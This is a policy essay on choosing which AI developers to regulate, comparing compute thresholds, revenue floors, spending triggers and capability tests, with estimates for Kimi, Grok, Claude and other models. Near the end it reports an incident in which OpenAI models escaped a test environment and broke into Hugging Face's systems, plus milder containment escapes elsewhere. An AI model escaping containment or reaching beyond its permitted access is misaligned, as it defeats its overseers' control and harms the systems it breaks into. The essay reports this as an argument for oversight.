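The scores of Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 are too close to say which model is better, yet xAI used about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot. A threshold of 10^25 includes Grok 4 and GPT-4 but excludes Kimi K2.5, even though GPT-4 scored 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5. If five points still correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete, Kimi K2.5 can complete tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4 can.

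Covering an obsolete model does little harm, but leaving out Kimi K2.5 may be a mistake, depending on the purpose of the threshold. Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released it, because GPT-5 had reached the same score the previous August. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models of the day could reasonably ignore it. But if the aim is to cover every model with capabilities that worried lawmakers when they chose the threshold, Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, belongs on the list.

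### How far to trust the comparison

The factor of 86 is uncertain because Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 "speculative", which allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. At the low end of that range, Grok 4 took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the EU's threshold and almost three times the figure for Kimi K2.5. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is more reliable, but if it is too low by a factor of just 1.7, that model is above the threshold too.

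Grok 4 is also an extreme case. By comparison, GPT-5 took an estimated 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored two points higher. Part of the compute gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is due to time, because Moonshot released its model more than six months after xAI did. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, that delay accounts for a factor of about 2.7. The remaining factor of 32 could come from other savings by Moonshot, an inefficient run at xAI or a bad estimate.

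Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, so using those estimates to test whether compute tracks benchmark scores would be circular.

Two open-weight models allow a firmer comparison because their developers published enough to calculate the training compute directly. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 128. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 142. DeepSeek-R1 therefore scores higher despite being well below the EU's compute threshold, while Llama used nearly four times the threshold.

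The scores have a weakness too. They may overstate how close Kimi K2.5 was to the leaders, because the index relies mostly on public tests and open-weight models were about four months further behind on private ones. At 14 points a year, four months is roughly five points. Subtracting them would put Kimi K2.5 at about 143, level with Claude Opus 4 and still far above GPT-4.

### Mixture-of-experts models

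Most large models no longer use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. The experts that aren't picked add nothing to the training compute for that token, but they keep what they have learned from other tokens.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the active share at roughly one parameter in eight for GPT-4 and one in 30 for Kimi K2. That difference can decide whether a law applies. Take a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

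| Share of parameters active | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All | 9 × 10^25 |
| One in 8 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| One in 30 | 3 × 10^24 |

These three models would not be equally good. A sparse model is generally weaker than a dense one of the same total size, but stronger than a dense one trained with the same compute. So as developers learn to train sparser models, they get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Leaders and followers can both use this technique, so it lowers the compute they both need and doesn't by itself explain why one company needs less than another.

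### Reinforcement learning after the main training

Compute used for reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores far more than the same amount used for pretraining. In an analysis written with authors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks using that compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering rather than from the extra training.

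DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, solved 10% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts of pretraining loss, where lower is better, add evidence from inside the companies. 机器之心 lists OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index:

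| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic did not test every model in the same configuration. Neither problem could easily explain a 22-point rise among OpenAI's own models.

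The American state laws and the EU both count reinforcement learning toward the total, but the total gives every operation the same weight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but the experiments with o1 and R1-Zero make it a good explanation.

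This advantage may shrink. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total training compute. Developers would then also need a large amount of training compute to make this kind of progress, so more of them would exceed a compute threshold.

### Compute spent on answers

Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. A model with 33 billion active parameters therefore uses roughly 1.3 × 10^13 operations to write a 200-token answer, and a hundred times as many to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one can't, though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

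Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 does substantially better on tests when it can use tools, and Claude Code makes a Claude model better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. A company can therefore improve an open-weight model's performance without training anything, and the improvement won't count toward any training-compute threshold for developers.

### Does the teacher's compute count?

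There is no settled way to count the compute used in distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs. The count could include the operations used to train the student, generate the outputs and train the teacher. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's training. In an early example of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, its teacher, with about 3% of the training compute.

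Suppose a follower uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model, partly on 32 billion tokens from a teacher model the size of GPT-5. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which hardly changes the total. Adding the teacher's training would bring the total to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI says the EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which President Biden's executive order left out. This can matter in unusual cases such as Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model that relied heavily on text from GPT-4o. Generating that data took about 25% of the pretraining budget. But as the example shows, including synthetic data doesn't settle whether counts based on training compute miss developers who have caught up.

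If the teacher's training compute counted in full, someone who fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand answers from GPT-5 would become the developer of a model above the threshold. A follower using a closed teacher also couldn't calculate its own total, because it wouldn't know the teacher's training compute. Leaving that compute out is simpler, but it produces the lowest counts for the developers who rely most on teacher models.

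Other compute is also hard to assign. Developers train separate reward models to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools and tasks. Epoch AI says that current rules don't neatly capture this compute, although it affects what the final model can do.

### Claude models below 10^26

The problem also affects leading developers. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. In 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick had overestimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taking it for a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic told him it wasn't one, in a correction that Willison (2025) quoted.

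Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic is probably still covered by California's SB 53, because one model above 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier developer, and Kaplan said only that "most" Claude models are below that threshold. But according to the National Law Review, the law requires a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold. On Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would not have required a report, although Anthropic can publish reports voluntarily.

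How training compute is added up could change that for some models. New York's law also counts later training, so a developer that keeps training one base model can cross the threshold without a large new run. In the thread under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5. If the second guess is right, the figure for Opus 4.8 depends on whether it includes the compute used to train that base model.

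A developer that stayed at the frontier while training below 10^26 FLOP would have no obligations under the California, New York and Illinois laws, however large its revenue. Followers are much closer to that position than Anthropic is. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, matching a 10^26 FLOP model takes about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP after four months and 4 × 10^25 after six, so a follower can catch up within months and still stay below the threshold.

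Nesov thinks compute limits can still be useful despite the disclosure, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need large runs. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, training an equally strong model would still take 10^26 FLOP. But both assumptions are guesses, and at the same rate of progress the requirement would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. backslashN calls the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller runs are easier to hide.

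机器之心 reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. That would extend the rules to competitors but change little for Anthropic, which is probably covered already. Anthropic's disclosure supports its case, but only Anthropic could have revealed the facts in it.

### Have the largest followers crossed 10^25?

Moonshot probably has, with Kimi K3. No public estimate of the model's training compute seems to exist, but Kimi K2.5 offers a starting point. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2.8 times as many as Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot kept the same active share and the same amount of data, the total would be:

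2.8 × (5.8 × 10^24) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

For Kimi K3 to be below the EU's threshold, Moonshot would have had to cut the data by almost 40% or make the model much sparser, with about one parameter in 50 active instead of one in 30. Either is possible, and both together could put it well below the threshold. With one parameter in 20 active, as in Amazon's Ergo, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^25. All of these figures are far below 10^26. Reaching 10^26 with one parameter in 30 active would take around 180 trillion tokens, six times the data implied by the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

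Ergo is in a similar position, at about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if Amazon trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Unless Amazon has done a much larger run without disclosing it, the company is not a frontier developer under California law, even though its model is within six months of the frontier. Both models are probably above the EU's threshold, but not by much. After another year of sixfold progress, a company could match Kimi K3 with less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

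### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds never expected them to measure capability precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to detect potentially risky models, then use evaluations and risk assessments to choose appropriate precautions. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures as the technology and the market change.

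For that job, compute has practical advantages. Developers know it before training, and an auditor can check it afterwards from records of how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. The result means roughly the same thing at every company. The California Department of Technology has to weigh similar considerations when it recommends changes to the state's definitions, and it favors tests that developers can apply early and easily. Outsiders can't easily verify training compute, though, as the mistaken estimates for Claude show.

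*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why relying on training compute worked well at first. While progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, those runs needed scarce chips and energy that regulators could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. Reinforcement learning and distillation have made size a less reliable predictor. The need for chips and energy has weakened less, since even Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

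False alarms are tolerable in a first filter. If a rule covers a model as weak as GPT-4, a regulator can briefly review the model and move on. Missed models are a bigger problem, because the filter gives nobody a reason to review them. This favors a low threshold, and it makes the defense of compute thresholds as a first filter more convincing in Europe than in California. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities justify it, so it could have designated Kimi K2.5. California's legislature dropped the proposed power to adjust coverage by regulation, so a model below 10^26 FLOP stays uncovered there unless the legislature changes the law.

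## Which ways of choosing the regulated developers hold up as the field grows?

No single rule keeps covering the right developers as the field grows. Compute thresholds either cover more models every year or miss followers like Moonshot, and minimum revenue requirements can miss them too. A rule for companies that spend heavily on AI would keep the leaders covered even if their models need less compute. Government tests of what models can do would identify the strongest followers.

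### The dispute over the EU's threshold

France and Germany pushed to change the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP before the duties attached to it began. In January 2025, France asked the European Commission to update the threshold by August 2, when those duties would start (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany was pressing for a higher threshold too. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

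France has an interest in a threshold of 10^26 because it would free Mistral from the extra duties. Mistral is the only European company on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named its Large 2 model among those already over the current threshold.

Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts without a national champion to protect also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already has a version of this, since a provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

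The most detailed proposal came from Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre that shares its title with the 2024 paper on using compute as a first filter. They recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they thought the lower threshold caught too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, but it is part of a set of six that informed the Commission's guidelines for developers, according to the European Commission (2025).

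Raising the compute threshold would not address two objections from CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. It argues that a compute threshold departs from the principle that law should not favor one technology over another, and that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, which adjusts the details of a law without a new legislative proposal. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update.

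As far as the public record shows, the threshold had not changed by early December. Three bodies that advise on the Act met in November: the AI Board of member states, the Advisory Forum of outside groups, and a scientific panel. Neither *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) nor the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions any discussion of the threshold at these meetings.

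### Thirty-six people

The number of covered models matters because few people are available to check them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

If each of them works 220 days a year and spends two-thirds of that time reviewing models, the unit has about 5,300 working days a year for reviews. A thorough review by six people over three months would take 330 of those days, so the unit could do 16 a year.

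| Threshold | New models a year | Working days per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, at the pace of 2024 | 24 | 220 |
| 10^25 FLOP, at the pace needed to reach the median forecast for 2028 | 48 | 110 |
| One tenth of the largest run (median forecast) | 14 to 16 | 330 to 380 |
| 10^26 FLOP, assuming 11 models since February 2025 | 6 | 880 |

At the current threshold, the unit could thoroughly review two-thirds of new models at the 2024 pace, or one-third at the faster pace. This assumes that each thorough review takes 330 person-days. A quick check by two people over two weeks would take only 20, so 36 people could check more than 250 models a year.

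The real workload could be lower because developers don't offer every model in the EU, and one safety framework can cover several models. It could also be higher because models already on the market need attention, and the AI Office has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

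Planning for this growth is difficult because the number of models is hard to forecast. When Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates up to August 2026, their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that governments may build too little capacity if they underestimate the number.

### Six rules and five developers

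The table applies six rules to five developers as of early December 2026. Anthropic represents the current leaders. The relative threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The capability test covers developers whose best public model is within six months of the frontier.

| Rule | Anthropic | Moonshot | DeepSeek | Mistral | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Probably covered | Narrowly missed | Probably covered | On the line |
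| Higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP | Probably covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Relative threshold | Probably covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Probably covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably missed |
| Tested capability | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |

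The EU's threshold gives the oddest result. It probably covers Mistral and may cover Inflection, which left the frontier in 2024, but it misses DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5. (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the Act may not apply to models released before August 2025, which could let Inflection off.)

DeepSeek's exemption is also fragile. Epoch AI's estimate of V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues note that the two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by a factor of two. The exemption may also depend on which computations are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes proposals to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, because developers could then keep large parts of their work out of the total. Including them could easily raise V4-Pro's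 total to the threshold.

The same company can also have different duties in different places. Moonshot and Mistral probably have systemic-risk models under EU law but are not frontier developers under California law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American states and other countries still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

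Three of the rules cover only Anthropic among these five. They would give different results over time, though, and they fail for different reasons.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

A higher threshold would let a small team concentrate on a few models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would currently cover about as many models as Erben and colleagues wanted, assuming that 11 models have passed it, which is a generous guess.

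Raising the threshold tenfold would bring only temporary relief, because Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP about two years after GPT-4 passed 10^25. That is why Erben and colleagues recommended two reviews a year. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would roughly double at each review.

The bigger problem is that a threshold of 10^26 would exempt Mistral, as France presumably hopes, but also Moonshot and probably Amazon, the two open-weight developers closest to the frontier. Because the EU's duties apply to each model separately, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also lose their systemic-risk status unless the Commission designated them individually.

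Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them through post-training that takes little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. Since then, Z.ai has turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without repeating the initial training run, and Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Large runs may still matter for the next big advance, but the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is weaker than when Erben and colleagues made it.

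Legally, the threshold doesn't have to catch every model, because the Commission can designate a model below it. But someone has to find and test those models, and the Commission's February note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had de-prioritized. A higher threshold makes that work more important.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold would keep the number of models steadier without repeated decisions by officials, although the 90% range in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is still 6 to 35 new models a year. It would also drop developers that leave the frontier. Inflection-2 used well over a tenth of the training compute of the largest known run in 2023, but Inflection would have been exempt by February 2025, when Grok-3 set a new record.

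Erben and colleagues see three problems with a threshold that jumps whenever someone finishes a huge training run. Developers could not plan around it, leaders could time their disclosures to move it, and it would keep rising even if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

A leading developer could free its rivals from regulation by announcing a huge training run, or keep them regulated by hiding one.

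One remedy would be to tie the threshold to the overall growth trend instead of a single run. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing projected ranges in advance. This would help developers plan and make manipulation harder, but the threshold could rise too fast and miss models it is meant to cover. If the EU had started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2025 and raised the threshold 4.5-fold a year, it would now be about 4 × 10^26. Among models with a public estimate, only Grok-3 and Grok 4 would be above it. Most Claude models from 2026 would be far below.

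A relative threshold is a good way to limit the number of regulated models but a poor way to choose them when leaders make progress by other means.

### A revenue floor

The main argument for a revenue floor, like those in California and New York, is that it spares small firms a disproportionate expense. The cost of writing a safety framework and testing models doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of $500 million in revenue but 10% of $20 million. Revenue is also easier to check than a FLOP estimate, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

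But a revenue floor may exempt open-weight developers, who can give their best models away, even though their models are the hardest for regulators to withdraw. The floor works best for exempting firms that are both small and far from the frontier, and a high compute threshold would usually exempt those firms anyway.

California's lighter tier would cover a well-funded start-up that does a very large training run, but not Moonshot, which is probably far below the compute threshold.

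Lowering the compute line for large developers to 10^25, as Anthropic has urged, would probably bring in Amazon, because its affiliates' revenue counts and its Ergo model is probably just above 10^25. Moonshot's coverage would depend on its sales. Combining this compute line with a revenue test would cover rich followers and leave out poor ones, which is fair to small firms, but a developer's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are.

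### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company as a whole. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten companies are at the American frontier.

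Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating frontier AI is more like regulating banks than drugs, because models change constantly and their safety depends on the systems around them. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it hardly changes after leaving the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

Rules for individual models would miss dangers that don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold.

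The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a model or as training. Under a compute rule, lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used by a failed run that restarts from an earlier point, or by a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. Companies would also have to disclose any risky decisions they made between reports.

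Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, far above the trigger, so the spending test would still cover it even if none of its models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Counting planned spending also matters. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Unless salaries and other research costs more than doubled that figure, a test based only on past spending would not have covered it when it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

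A developer could try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this, for example through banking rules that treat companies under common control as one. An artificial split would also be easy to spot with only a few companies to watch.

The proposal is less certain to cover followers. At the price DeepSeek reported for V3, the final training run for Kimi K3 would have cost roughly $27 million to $41 million, and $1 billion, the proposal's trigger, would pay for at least 24 such runs. Moonshot also pays for experiments, staff and serving customers, so it may exceed the trigger, but it could clearly build a strong model while spending less. For the same reason, it is unclear whether DeepSeek and Mistral exceed the trigger.

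Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became highly dangerous. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and, if there aren't too many followers, a second company-based framework for them. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem, but reply that the leaders would still create risks of their own and need special oversight. That is a convincing reason to adopt the rule for leaders, but the rule would still not cover followers.

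A fixed dollar amount also becomes outdated. The $1 billion trigger is already about a fortieth of what Anthropic spends on compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a dollar trigger to need fewer updates than a model-based one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is plausible for the leaders, although six developers passed the same benchmark score within weeks in mid-2026. A rising number of companies would still be easier to handle than a rising number of models, because each company may release several models a year.

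### Testing what models can do

Choosing developers by the tested capability of their models comes closest to what lawmakers care about. It would cover Moonshot regardless of its compute, revenue or spending, and it would exempt Mistral and Inflection as long as their models stayed far behind.

Regulators would have to choose between a moving and a fixed capability level. The six-month test in the table moves with the frontier, so it does not cover DeepSeek. A fixed level set at GPT-4's score would easily cover it. But better methods let more developers reach a fixed level every year, and many of them would be small.

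Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that such a rule would discourage testing. If finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. They add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of these properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to test for.

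The incentive problem is much smaller if governments do the testing. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after Moonshot announced the model. Testers don't need the developer's cooperation when a model's weights are open. A developer might respond by limiting dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot reportedly did, which would be a partial success.

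The choice of test remains a weakness. A rule covering every developer within five points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index would have dropped Moonshot in October just because the index changed. A legal test would need a fixed procedure, private questions and a margin for error. It would also be better to base the test on specific dangers, such as hacking, than on a general index.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Its failure to reflect gains from reinforcement learning, such as those of o1 over GPT-4o, would rule out using it to choose which developers to regulate.

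Paying for tests would also burden small firms most. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The firm calls this defensible in principle but notes that a well-funded lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. A government could pay for the first round of tests and place duties only on developers whose models exceed the limit. The main expense is skilled staff, because computing costs little. Ten attempts at the British institute's 32-step attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2.

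### Developers in other countries

A regulator may not be able to reach the developers it chooses to regulate. The EU claims the broadest reach, since its rules apply wherever a developer is based. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* says that models trained and offered only in China are outside the EU's scope, and warns that thresholds could make developers less willing to release models in places that have them.

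Fines are a weak threat to a small foreign company. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with less than €500 million in turnover faces a fine of at most €15 million, which is less than the estimated cost of Kimi K3's final training run. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. This could hurt a company that sells a hosted service in Europe, but it can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

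Verification is harder abroad too. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware records with its model's size and data, or asking cloud companies how much computing power a customer used. But they say it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data, and much of this checking would need international cooperation. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but regulators have to take the developer's word for how much data it was trained on. Spending is no easier to verify, since a private company in Beijing has little reason to show its accounts to EU regulators. Once a model's weights are public, capability is the only one of these measures that a regulator can check from anywhere.

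The United States has stronger tools, but so far officials have threatened to use them against Moonshot over alleged theft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology. If Moonshot uses export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand, as Michael Kratsios alleges, it already has a way around some of those restrictions.

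### Combining a company rule with government tests

A rule based on company spending keeps the leading developers covered, including their internal models, which outside testers may never see, but it misses followers that spend little. A capability test can catch those followers, and it works best on open-weight models.

Combining the two looks feasible even with the AI Office's current staff. On the same assumptions as before, two people assigned to each of ten large companies would take about 2,900 of the unit's 5,300 working days. Quick checks of 24 other models a year would take 480 more. The remaining 1,900 days would be enough for five thorough reviews of the followers whose results looked most worrying.

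The Commission could start testing and designating followers now, but EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act to attach duties to companies instead of models. Until they do, the 10^25 threshold is worth keeping as an easy way to find models to check, even if few of them get a full review. Raising the threshold first would drop Moonshot and Amazon before anything else covered them.

Timing remains a problem under any combination. Testers need access to a model before they can designate it, and if a developer publishes the weights without warning, testers get access on the same day as everyone else.

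## What do rules for the leaders achieve if others catch up within months?

Rules for the leaders can give everyone else warning of a new danger and defenders a few months to prepare. The rules can't keep the danger from spreading, because a developer outside them will probably reach the same level within a year. Rules can also prevent accidents at the leading companies, which is worth doing however close the followers are.

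### Leaders meet new dangers first

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its test environments, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own, and noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

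Developers with weaker models could therefore learn about the problem before their own models were able to cause it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to discuss these incidents publicly, but a legal duty to report them matters most for a company that would not do so voluntarily.

For misuse, the benefit is time. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, named this time the "adaptation buffer" in 2025. It starts when experts can clearly forecast that AI will soon have some dangerous capability, and ends when that capability is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the lag:

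adaptation buffer = warning before a leader reaches the capability + lag

If tests in January show that a leader will probably reach a given capability level in April, and an open-weight model reaches it in November, the lag is seven months but society has ten months to prepare. In 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens. On that view, the buffer for biology has already lasted more than a year, though nobody has published an estimate of the lag.

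AISI uses a narrower idea, "preparation time", for the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Toner's buffer also covers work that needs no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how to recover from a large cyberattack.

Toner argues that a rule can keep applying to the few companies at the frontier, but that a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year. Restricting access to that capability would require increasingly intrusive controls on more and more people. Toner therefore supports modest delays to the spread of dangerous models, but only to allow time to build defenses.

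Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work to reduce the harm those systems can do.

Toner admits the buffer might be too short, or that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. If the danger is that developers lose control of a very capable model, preparing society may not help much, and rules for the leaders have to prevent the accident.

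### Seven months with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest test of preparation time so far. Anthropic expected hacking abilities like the model's to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It therefore gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI puts the cost of this program, Project Glasswing, at over $100 million.

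| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and launches Glasswing | 0 |
| April 30 | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is nearly as good at hacking | 23 |
| May 22 | About 50 partners and Anthropic have found over 10,000 serious flaws | 45 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards | 63 |
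| Late August | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3, which may match Mythos Preview | About 143 |
| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably does | 211 |

Defenders therefore had five to seven months. They may still have an advantage in writing exploits, a skill AISI did not test in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

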